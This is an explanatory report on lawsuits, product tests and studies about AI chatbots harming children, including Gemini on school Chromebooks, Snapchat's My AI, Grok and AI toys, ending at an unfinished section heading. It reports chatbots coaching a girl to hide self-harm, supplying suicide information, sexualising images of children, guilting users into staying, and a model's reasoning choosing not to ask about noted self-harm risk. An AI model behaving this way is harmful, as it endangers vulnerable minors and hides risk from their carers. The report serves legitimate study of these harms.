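On November 2, 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in California state court. The complaint calls her Emma. BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) describes the lawsuit as the first known to accuse Google of negligence over AI built into Chromebooks, the low-cost laptops that many American schools give pupils.

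Emma's school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT on her Chromebook, but not Google Search. She reached a chatbot there through AI Mode, a feature that uses Gemini to answer questions in a continuing conversation.

*Emma v. Google* (EdTech Law Center, 2026) gives the account of the family's lawyers. AI Mode first appeared in response to an ordinary search, and Emma began using it heavily in December 2025. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, late into the night and as soon as she woke up. At one point she asked it "how do i stop my addiction of asking ai random questions". She had been a straight-A pupil with no history of mental illness. According to the complaint, Gemini convinced her that she had several serious psychological disorders, gave her information when she asked about ways to end her life, and helped her plan her funeral. It also allegedly coached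 her on hiding her distress and self-harm from her family and friends.

The alleged diagnoses set this case apart from those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Emma wrote that she had been happy three months earlier and that "appareantly i am probably severely depressed but no one knows". The word "apparently" suggests that she got the idea from somewhere, though the message does not show where. A chatbot could reinforce such a belief if a child describes a bad week, reads the name of a disorder in the reply, and describes the next week in those terms. The conversation would then contain more and more text that seems to confirm the diagnosis. A child who is used to looking up facts on a search page may also be more likely to believe what it displays.

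On March 17 the school's monitoring program, made by another company, flagged a Google document titled "Funeral", which Emma had begun on February 13. The alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier but still received its alerts because the program was set up wrongly. Emma's mother, who was away from home, logged into her daughter's school account and watched her writing a suicide note until Emma's father intervened. Emma had an emergency psychiatric evaluation and now sees a therapist every week, according to the New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026).

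The complaint states that Google's own products never issued an alert. The school's program took 32 days to flag the document, and its warning reached the family partly by luck. Still, the program shows that software could detect signs of danger on a school account and notify an adult. Google could reply that automatic alerts produce false alarms and expose children's private questions to school staff. The parents also allege that Google withholds records of AI conversations on student accounts, although adults with ordinary accounts can see theirs in full. They say they did not know that Emma had access to Gemini, which supports their failure-to-warn claim.

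Causation may be easier to argue here than in the Raine case because, if the complaint is right, Emma had no earlier illness that Google could blame. She also survived, so she can testify. But many people first become depressed in their early teens, and a girl who was already becoming ill might have turned to the chatbot more, so her rising use fits either explanation. The full logs, which Google should have, could show whether she described symptoms before the chatbot suggested disorders.

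### What Google's executives are said to have known

The complaint's most serious accusation is that Google's leaders, including chief executive Sundar Pichai and co-founder Sergey Brin, knew Gemini 3 Flash was the company's most dangerous model yet but released it in December 2025 anyway to gain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the complaint says Google rushed the model out months ahead of schedule, and that Pichai and Brin ordered Gemini added throughout the company's products.

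As evidence that the model was dangerous, the complaint cites tests by KORA, a non-profit research group that measures how safely AI models respond to children. The complaint says that Gemini 3 Flash scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor and handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately only 7% of the time. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, KORA's own summary, also reports that the Gemini 3 models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models KORA tested averaged only 28% on mental health, and 7% would be far below even that low average.

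These scores have limits that matter for Emma's case. KORA's later article on children's apps, *We evaluated the AI apps kids use*, explains that an AI system plays the child and that the conversations are too short to show what weeks of use can do. Another test gave a much better result. Koetsier's *Gemini 3 Just Scored 100% On A Critical Test* reports that Gemini 3 was the first major model to get a perfect score on CARE, which measures how well models respond to self-harm and mental health crises. The article does not say whether this result applies to the Flash version. Even if it does, a model could respond well to an obvious crisis and still handle a teenager's vaguer worries badly.

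The timing is a bigger problem for the claim about what executives knew. Herlin's article cites a survey from February 2026, so KORA published those results at least two months after Google released the model. Pichai and Brin cannot have read them before the release. They could have learned the same thing from Google's internal tests, but the lawyers' announcement quotes no internal test or message. The alleged order to put Gemini into more products is evidence of a strategy, but it doesn't show that either man thought the model was dangerous.

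There is better evidence that Google had been warned. In September 2025, three months before the release, Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both the under-13 and the teenage versions of Gemini "High Risk" and found that they failed to recognise serious mental health symptoms. The charity tested earlier models in the Gemini app, not AI Mode, so Google could not have learned from the report that the next model would be worse, but it did have a reason to check a new model before releasing it to schoolchildren.

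Google told AFP that it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. It says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass those safeguards. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, replied that Emma "was able to keep going back over and over and over again". In its published statement, Google did not address what its executives knew or why it chose that release date.

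The family can win without proving the accusation about executives. Fraudulent concealment, one of the eight claims, generally requires actual knowledge, but negligence and strict liability do not. Emma's parents also sue under California's new companion chatbot law. KORA's most useful result for the family may be that one design change improved every model. When testers told the models they were talking to a child of a particular age, scores rose by an average of 26 points overall and 14 on psychological safety. Google knows when someone is using a school account and could easily have given the model that information, though a model that started at 7% would still fail most of the time after a 14-point gain.

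### Schools and the default setting

In August 2026 Google turned on the Gemini chatbot for many pupils who used its Classroom software. The change affected only schools that had already given pupils access to the Gemini app or a related tool. Google did not ask the schools first, and several administrators learned of the change afterwards (Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*).

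After protests from parents and teachers, Google partly reversed course on November 3. It said it would switch off its AI tools for school pupils unless administrators turned them on, but it would also switch off Google Search, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). The change takes effect in 2027, and schools that refuse the AI tools will lose Search (McNeal, *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, 2026). Emma's parents had filed their suit the day before the announcement, but their lawyers didn't publicise it until the day after, so the suit probably did not cause Google's decision.

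A school can now refuse AI in Search only by giving up Search itself, which teachers rely on. If it keeps Search, it can choose between the existing AI features and a new one meant to help with schoolwork. A Google executive told the New York Times that the company could not offer Search without AI because the two are "deeply integrated". However, ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reported that Los Angeles has disabled both AI Mode and the AI summaries on its pupils' devices. This suggests that a school version without them is at least technically feasible, although it does not prove that Emma's school could have done the same a year earlier.

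That July, Common Sense Media (2026) ran more than 2,600 searches to test the search features, using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. The AI answers missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts, and some recommended an eating disorder helpline that had closed in 2023. The charity published this four months after Emma's crisis, so it isn't evidence of what Google knew then. It will matter to any family whose child is harmed later, because it gave Google a specific public warning about AI Mode.

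On December 1, parents from eight states filed a class action in federal court in Texas. They want an order removing Gemini from Google's education products and are not seeking damages. Their lawyers say Google wanted to win the AI race and turn pupils into lifelong customers (Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026)). Google replied that it designs its tools to support learning, "not maximize screen time or engagement", and that schools control them. The claim about lifelong customers is plausible, since Google's laptops are in about 80% of American classrooms according to the lawsuit, but it is the lawyers' inference.

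### Snapchat's My AI

Snap released My AI, which initially ran on OpenAI's technology, to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to everyone on April 19. West Virginia sued Snap on November 5, 2026, three weeks after suing OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026), the state alleges that Snap tested the chatbot only briefly and used the paying subscribers, including thousands of teenagers, to "test new features at scale".

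The state relies partly on tests that the Washington Post reported in 2023. My AI told a user who claimed to be 15 how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. It also gave a user who claimed to be 12 tips for making a first sexual encounter with a 31-year-old man "romantic". These replies came from a few test conversations, so they don't show how often real children received similar advice. But the tests were simple, and the Post's published findings gave Snap a warning more than a month before it released the chatbot to all users.

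Regulators were slow to act on My AI and achieved little. In October 2023 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, provisionally found that Snap had failed to properly assess the chatbot's privacy risks to teenagers. It closed the case in May 2024 without a fine, after Snap produced a better assessment. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced, unusually, that it had referred a complaint about My AI's risks to young users to the Justice Department. Snap said the complaint was inaccurate and lacked concrete evidence. Andrew Ferguson, who became the commission's chairman days later, opposed the complaint. The Justice Department had brought no public case by the end of 2025.

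Utah made similar claims about My AI in a June 2025 suit. West Virginia's suit also covers sexual exploitation and compulsive use of Snapchat (Dickerson, 2026, *McCuskey sues Snapchat for child safety, cites two deaths*), so a penalty might have little to do with the chatbot. In January 2024, nine months after My AI's general release, Snap gave parents a way to stop it from answering their children.

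### Grok's companions and images of children

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users inside X and also has its own app. In July 2025 the company added animated companions to the app, including Ani, a flirtatious anime character. The app kept a score of how much Ani liked the user, and a high score unlocked more sexual behaviour. Apple's App Store rated the app as suitable for ages 12 and over. xAI offered a Kids Mode, but Common Sense Media found in January 2026 that it did not work reliably, and rated Grok among the worst chatbots it had assessed.

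A much larger scandal involved children who may never have used Grok. In late December 2025, people on X began asking it to edit photographs of real women and girls to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate for children is rougher because it is based on only about a hundred images in the sample and on the group's judgement of how old people looked.

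Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" generated by Grok. His statement does not contradict the estimate, which also counted children in underwear or swimwear. X first restricted image editing to paying subscribers, then said in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations that month.

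Parental controls could not have protected these children, because a stranger needed only a child's photograph. The safeguard had to be in Grok. xAI made the January changes quickly, which suggests that it could have added a safeguard before the release.

### Talking toys

Parents choose to buy AI toys, but they may not realise that the toys contain much the same technology as chatbots for adults. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published in November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several AI toys by talking to them about subjects a child might raise and about subjects unsuitable for children. The toys included Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Miko 3, a small robot.

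The toys usually deflected unsuitable questions at first, but their safeguards weakened in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. OpenAI had described the same weakness in ChatGPT three months earlier. Kumma did worst, telling testers where to find dangerous household objects and discussing sexual fetishes in detail, sometimes introducing new sexual topics itself. The testers were adults looking for failures. A four-year-old would be unlikely to ask about most of these things, but might well talk to the bear for an hour, long enough for its safeguards to weaken.

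FoloToy stopped selling its toys, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models for breaking OpenAI's rules. FoloToy put Kumma back on sale less than two weeks later, after what it called a week of review and testing. In December, PIRG reported that another company's toy, Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, also discussed sexual topics.

A family suing over a toy would not have to argue about whether it is a product, since a teddy bear plainly is one. Collecting damages could be harder, because a small foreign toymaker may have little money that an American court can reach. The family might then sue the company that supplied the model, using the component theory that Judge Conway allowed against Google in the Garcia case. OpenAI's quick action against FoloToy would help the family show that a supplier can control what toymakers do with its models, but it would also let OpenAI argue that it enforced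 its rules as soon as it learned of the problem.

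## What surveys, product tests and studies show about harm

The lawsuits describe a few children in detail but do not show how often chatbots harm children. Surveys record what young people say about their own use, and product tests show what a chatbot writes in a given situation. To find out whether chatbots cause harm, researchers have to follow the same people over time or randomly assign some to use a chatbot. Nearly all such studies have enrolled adults.

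### What young people report

Most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice say it helps. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). About 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of that group, 25% found the advice very helpful, 67% somewhat helpful and 8% not helpful.

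This survey is the best evidence of benefit to young people. Four in ten US teenagers who have had a major depressive episode in the past year get no mental health care, so some of them may have nobody else to talk to. But the ratings measure satisfaction, and the researchers point out that chatbots could earn high ratings by flattering users, even if the advice is poor. The survey asked about ordinary bad moods, so it provides little evidence of how well chatbots serve a suicidal 14-year-old. About 42% of the people invited did not complete it.

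Of those who had sought advice, roughly 63% had told nobody about these conversations, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

An earlier survey by the same research group, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), found a lower share seeking such advice in early 2025, 13.1%. But regular use hardly changed. The share of all respondents who asked at least monthly works out at 8.6% in the first survey (65.5% of advice-seekers) and 8.2% in the second (42.8% of advice-seekers). The growth seems to have come from people who asked only occasionally. The comparison is rough, because the wording of the questions changed slightly and each sample had only about a thousand people, but it is a reason not to treat rising use as rising dependence.

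In the March 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The charity acknowledges that loneliness could lead to AI use or AI use to loneliness. Of the children who had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, a quarter sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. The polling firm SSRS explains in *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) that it reached the children through parents on its survey panel, which may have made some children less candid.

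The charity's 2025 survey of AI companions is weaker evidence. According to Fair Observer's *Kids' AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms* (2026), 31% of teenagers found conversations with companions at least as satisfying as those with real friends. But Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey report, told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, even though the question defined the term. EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) also notes that 341 of the 1,060 teenagers came from a panel that was not a random sample.

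*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. Users wrote that chatbot companions comforted them, let them explore their identity and gave them practice for relationships. They also described emotional dependence and disruption to their schoolwork and friendships. Some felt guilt, obligation or grief towards a chatbot although they knew it was artificial. This casts doubt on a popular safeguard, reminding users that a character is not a real person. Character.AI was already showing such reminders when Sewell Setzer used it. People who post about a companion on Reddit probably have stronger feelings about it than most users, so the posts cannot show how common these experiences are.

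### What chatbots write to simulated teenagers

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published a test of ChatGPT using accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one depressed, one fixated on losing weight and one interested in alcohol and drugs. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) reports that researchers sent each of their 60 prompts 20 times and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. Testers could easily get round refusals by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but still gave detailed, personalised plans.

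CCDH, a campaign group, chose prompts about dangerous subjects, so the 53% does not show how often a teenager's ordinary conversation goes wrong. The 1,200 responses also cover only 60 situations. CCDH ran the repeated tests through OpenAI's interface for software developers, which may not have all the safeguards of the ChatGPT app. Still, a child needs no technical skill to say that a question is for a friend.

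Three months later, researchers from Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts and protections where available. Their scenarios drew on the psychiatrists' experience with patients and covered conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that responses to explicit mentions of suicide had improved significantly. In longer conversations, where symptoms came out gradually, the chatbots missed warning signs, got distracted by side issues and often attributed psychiatric problems to medical or lifestyle causes. The testers concluded that teenagers should not use chatbots for emotional support. The test alone does not fully support this conclusion, because the testers did not measure what happens to teenagers who use chatbots, or to similar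 teenagers who have no one else to ask.

The most detailed test so far, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbot models. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, a language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another model graded the replies against 22 safety criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied. The failure rate fell to 24.9% when the researchers told the models that the user was 13 to 17 and to put safety first. Without those instructions, the rates ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

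The scoring was strict because the researchers ran each scenario in several versions, with the teenager behaving differently in each, and a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version. Without the instruction, failure rates were much lower in individual conversations where the chatbot had offered outside help, at 19.9% when the teenager accepted the help and 23.7% when they declined it.

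The instruction worked very unevenly. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and failures to keep a romantic or sexual boundary fell from 26% to 5%. But the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where those signs appeared. It is easy to tell a model not to play a girlfriend, but one paragraph of instructions apparently isn't enough to make it recognise that a teenager who is giving away belongings may be in danger. For the lawsuits, this suggests that a cheap and feasible change would have prevented many romantic conversations with minors, but that plaintiffs who blame a missed warning sign may have to propose a more complicated fix.

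Mock and colleagues also tested what happens when a teenager argues. They copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot had set a limit, then had the teenager accept the limit in one copy and push back in another. The copies were identical up to that point, so the difference between them shows the effect of the pushback. Without the added instruction, pushback raised the failure rate by 11.8 percentage points on mental health diagnoses and by 11.9 points on help with substance misuse. Even with the instruction, the chatbots failed the mental health diagnosis criterion 60% of the time. These results make it more believable that Gemini convinced Emma she had several disorders, as alleged, although she used Google's AI Mode and the test cannot show what it told her.

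The researchers examined the reasoning that nine of the models wrote out before replying. In one case, Grok 4.7's reasoning identified that the teenager was still thinking about self-harm, and the model then chose not to ask about it. When a model's reasoning deliberately skipped or delayed a required step, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused help. Counsellors are trained to ask again in that situation, though a considerate friend might not.

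No real teenager took part in the test, and 20 exchanges is very little compared with the 300 messages that Adam Raine sent in a day. Clinicians checked the automated grading on only 30 conversations, where it agreed with them moderately well on the replies themselves. Clinicians also disagree with each other. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's experts agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. A small difference between two chatbots' scores may therefore mean nothing, but a fall from 54% to 15% is too large to dismiss for this reason.

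Tests can also show that a safer product is possible. In May 2026 Common Sense Media and the Stanford psychiatrists published a test of five apps sold specifically for therapy, based on more than 3,100 exchanges. They rated the popular app Wysa an "unacceptable" risk because it missed psychiatric emergencies and had no human oversight. With two apps used in schools, Alongside and Sonar, a trained person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of a simulated crisis, according to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026). The institute that ran the test is partly funded by companies whose technology it evaluates, though it says they don't influence the results. A service for a few schools can more easily afford staff to make such calls than one with hundreds of millions of users, so a general-purpose chatbot company could argue that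 this design isn't feasible for it.

Five of six major companion apps also discouraged users from leaving, according to an audit summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). They answered goodbyes with tactics such as guilt appeals and hints that the user was about to miss something. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a general-population sample. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep a feature that could make it harder for a child to put the phone down at night.

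### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

Loneliness is the effect researchers have studied most closely, and chatbots seem to relieve it in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured people's loneliness before and after conversations with a companion chatbot over a week, and found it fell by about a fifth on average. The researchers thought part of the gradual decline over the week might have come from the daily check-ins themselves, which may have felt caring.

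The relief from loneliness doesn't seem to accumulate. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks. Among 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with the games. Four weeks after the study ended, the games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. This counts against the idea that companions are addictive for everyone, but people assigned to use Replika may be less susceptible than people who seek out a companion because they are lonely.

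In another experiment, first-year university students texted either a randomly chosen fellow student or a highly supportive chatbot every day for two weeks. Only texting the student reduced loneliness (Petrova 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). Comparing the chatbot with a person is more useful than comparing it with word games, because the worry about companion chatbots is that they replace people. The participants were only a few years older than the teenagers in the lawsuits.

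*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, run by MIT and OpenAI. The 981 participants, adults with an average age of 40, were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than those who chose their own. At equal amounts of use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though this advantage faded with heavier use.

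People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. Press reports and advocates often cite this result as evidence of harm, but the researchers randomised the voice and the topic, not how long participants talked. A person whose month was going badly might have talked more for that reason. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

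The participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Adam Raine's alleged use was nearly four hours a day. A trial of 981 people would also be very unlikely to detect a rare catastrophe. If a chatbot drove one user in 10,000 into a crisis, the expected number of cases in the trial would be about 0.1.

The trial was part of a larger project with OpenAI, in which Phang and colleagues built automated classifiers to find emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations. According to an OpenAI study quoted by Fair Observer, an emotionally engaging chatbot "may manipulate users' socio-affective needs" and undermine their well-being in the longer term. This describes a risk, not a measured effect, but a plaintiff could use it to argue that OpenAI foresaw emotional harm.

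Two 2026 studies followed people for about a year. In one, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. They surveyed each person four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, which calls the study exploratory. On a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt later. Because the results depended on which measure was used, they are weak support for either side.

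Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied adult users of Character.AI, the product in the Garcia case. They surveyed 1,182 people and managed to question 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Both links were weak. For how intensively people used chatbots, the standardised coefficients were −0.17 and about 0.14, and multiplying them gives the size of the indirect link:

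−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, which would be hard to notice in any one person.

The researchers measured later chatbot use, time spent with people and final well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness could have led people to withdraw from friends and talk to chatbots more. The study's title nevertheless says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being. Chatbot use at the start of the year had no significant direct link to well-being at the end. The study also lost 63% of its participants. The researchers corrected for this statistically but could not rule out that those who left had fared differently.

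An average near zero can hide large effects on a few people. An earlier study from the same Stanford group, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), found lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions. Adolescents with similar vulnerabilities seem to be drawn to chatbots, since *I am here for you* (2025) found that a warm, relational style appeals especially to those who are socially and emotionally vulnerable. If the people most at risk are also most drawn to the product, a study of ordinary volunteers will understate the harm.

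*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of the evidence, states that findings from adults "do not automatically generalize to adolescents" but are a reason for concern because adolescents are still developing. It also cites pooled results suggesting that some conversational programs reduce depression and distress, though most of the studies were short and they differed a lot from each other. A randomised trial with teenagers would help, but few ethics committees would let researchers assign depressed teenagers to months of unsupervised chatbot use.

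### OpenAI's count of users in crisis

OpenAI can observe far more people than any trial can. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society calculated in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* that the first figure amounts to about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

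These are estimates of how many people show signs of distress in conversations with ChatGPT, and most of them may have been distressed beforehand. OpenAI published no breakdown by age, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 1.2 million were minors.

The estimate is also very sensitive to mistakes by the software that finds the conversations. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users truly show signs of suicidal planning, and that the software finds 800 of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 700 people. It would report about 1,500 cases, or 0.15% of users, but nearly half would be false alarms, and it would miss 200 people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations could change its figures significantly.

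### How many deaths would happen anyway

Many teenagers use chatbots, and some teenagers die by suicide. Some will therefore do both even if chatbots have no effect at all. The population estimates in the 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues imply that the United States has about 21.8 million people aged 13 to 17. Pew found that 64% of this age group used chatbots. The official suicide rate for these ages has been in the single digits per 100,000 a year recently, and the calculation below uses 6 as a round figure:

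21.8 million × 64% ≈ 14 million users

14 million × 6 / 100,000 ≈ 840 deaths a year

If chatbots neither caused nor prevented any suicides, about 840 teenage chatbot users would still die by suicide each year. Each increase of 1 per 100,000 in their suicide rate would add 140 deaths a year.

Most of the 840 would have used chatbots for homework or entertainment. But Pew also found that 12% of teenagers, about 2.6 million, had used them for emotional support or advice. At the average rate, around 160 of this group would die each year. Teenagers in this group are probably more troubled than average, and if their risk were three times as high for reasons unrelated to chatbots, about 470 would die. Many of those who died would leave painful conversations on their phones. Lawyers could find dozens of heartbreaking chat logs every year even if chatbots were harmless or saved lives overall.

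A real harm could go unnoticed in the national suicide rate. If chatbots raised the risk of suicide by 5% for all 14 million users, the same arithmetic gives 42 extra deaths a year, far more than the number of children whose deaths have led to the lawsuits described so far. But the whole age group has about 1,300 suicides a year, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 36 from one year to the next. Changes in drug use, access to weapons and mental health care would move it too. The trend in the national rate therefore can't show whether chatbots are safe or dangerous.

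Collecting more cases doesn't show how much chatbots affect the rate of harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports that The Human Line Project, a support group, had gathered through an online survey about AI's effects on mental health. Clinicians classified each report, which is a good way to learn what such harms look like. But people who had a good or unremarkable experience have little reason to contact a support group, and someone a chatbot talked out of suicide doesn't usually appear in a lawsuit. To estimate an effect, researchers would need to compare death or injury rates among similar young people who did and did not use a chatbot, or who used different versions of one.

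### What a chat log can add

A court has to decide whether a particular product contributed to a particular death, not whether chatbots raise the national suicide rate, and a chat log can help a great deal with that. It shows whether the child or the chatbot mentioned suicide first, whether the chatbot supplied information the child lacked, and whether it discouraged the child from telling someone. It can also show that the child changed a plan after a reply. For example, ChatGPT asked Adam Raine not to leave a sign that he hoped someone would find. If other evidence showed that he had been about to leave it and then did not, that would be much better evidence of causation than any number of hours spent chatting.

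However, a chat log omits anything the child never mentioned, such as a quarrel at school, and it can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently.

An expert could test part of that question by copying the conversation up to the disputed reply, as Mock and colleagues did with their simulated teenagers, and running it through another version of the model or the same version with a stricter instruction. If the new replies reliably included advice to talk to a parent, this would support the claim that a safer design was available. The jury would still have to judge whether the child would have followed that advice.

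### Which harms the evidence supports

There is strong evidence that chatbots have given harmful replies to users presented as minors, including sexual role-play, information about self-harm and encouragement to keep secrets. Journalists, campaigners and academics independently found such replies in products from several companies. A sexual conversation with a child is itself a wrong, so evidence of the conversation is most of what a plaintiff needs to establish that something wrong happened. In a suicide case, the plaintiff must also connect the reply to the death.

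It is plausible that heavy use makes some young people lonelier or more dependent, and that a chatbot can worsen a crisis in a child who is already suicidal. The Reddit posts and chat logs describe how this could happen, and the studies of adults are consistent with it but don't prove it. The claim that chatbots typically make their users lonelier has much weaker support, because the randomised trials found little or no average effect. The evidence that false diagnoses cause harm falls between these two in strength. Chatbots readily offer such diagnoses in tests, but no study has measured how often a healthy teenager comes to believe one and becomes ill.

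Nobody has measured how many deaths or suicide attempts chatbots have caused or prevented among minors. The effects of growing up with a companion chatbot from age nine are also unknown, because the products have not existed long enough.

The companies hold much of the data that could narrow these gaps. They can count how many accounts that probably belong to minors trigger self-harm warnings, how often the next reply is unsafe, and how many hours those users spend chatting at night. CCDH wants laws requiring companies to report how their safeguards perform in real use and to give researchers access. Zhang and colleagues had no such access and could not tell whether Character.AI had changed its models during their study. Companies would still need health authorities to link their records to deaths, and using children's private conversations this way would require strict privacy protection.

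The companies also run experiments that no university could match. When OpenAI tested its April 2025 update, which made the chatbot more flattering, it measured users' preferences and return visits. If its software was already scoring messages for self-harm, as the Raines allege, OpenAI could have used the same trial to check whether the update led to more conversations about suicide.

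## Do liability rules reward early release?

Companies can look for many of these harms before they release a chatbot, but testing takes time and a competitor may launch first. The Center for Humane Technology, a US advocacy group, argues that the law gives companies too little reason to delay release for testing. It wrote in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* that AI business models "revolve around rapid deployment" and that liability would make safety cost-effective.

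An early release immediately brings a company users, data, investment and a stronger market position. Users' conversations can help the company improve its next model, and people whose chatbot remembers them have a reason to stay. If the chatbot harms a child, the child and the family bear the loss. The company pays only if the family finds out what happened, sues, and wins or settles, often years later. It cannot pay more than it owns, and its shareholders generally lose no more than they invested. A company that cares only about money will therefore release the product whenever the gain exceeds what it expects to pay, even if the harm is far larger than both.

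In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan examines how tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, applies to AI developers. He thinks it would be equally unwise to treat developers as purely self-interested or to assume that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

### A worked example

Suppose a startup can release a companion chatbot now or spend six months testing it. Releasing it now gains the company $40 million and causes $200 million of harm that testing would have prevented. The families' claims have a 10% chance of success, and the company has $50 million, including the gain. If the claims succeed, it loses everything, so it expects to pay:

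10% × $50 million = $5 million

The company comes out $35 million ahead. The table shows what happens if the families' chances improve, if the company has more money, or both.

| Chance that claims succeed | Company's assets | Expected payment | Does early release pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | $5 million | Yes |
| 60% | $50 million | $30 million | Yes |
| 10% | $200 million | $20 million | Yes |
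| 60% | $200 million | $120 million | No |

A company with $50 million in assets profits from early release unless the claims against it have more than an 80% chance of success. The threshold is 20% for a company that can pay the full $200 million. A reform that helps families win would therefore restrain Google or Meta much more than it would restrain a startup.

Delaying payment lowers the cost further. If the company could earn 15% a year on its money, paying $30 million four years after the release would be equivalent to paying about $17 million at release.

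The example assumes that all the claims succeed or fail together, as they might if a court ruled that chatbots are not products. If juries instead decided hundreds of small claims separately and families won 60% of them, the judgments would total about $120 million. The company would almost certainly lose all of its $50 million, and early release would no longer be profitable. The argument is therefore strongest where a single legal ruling can defeat every family's claim.

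### Why families may never collect

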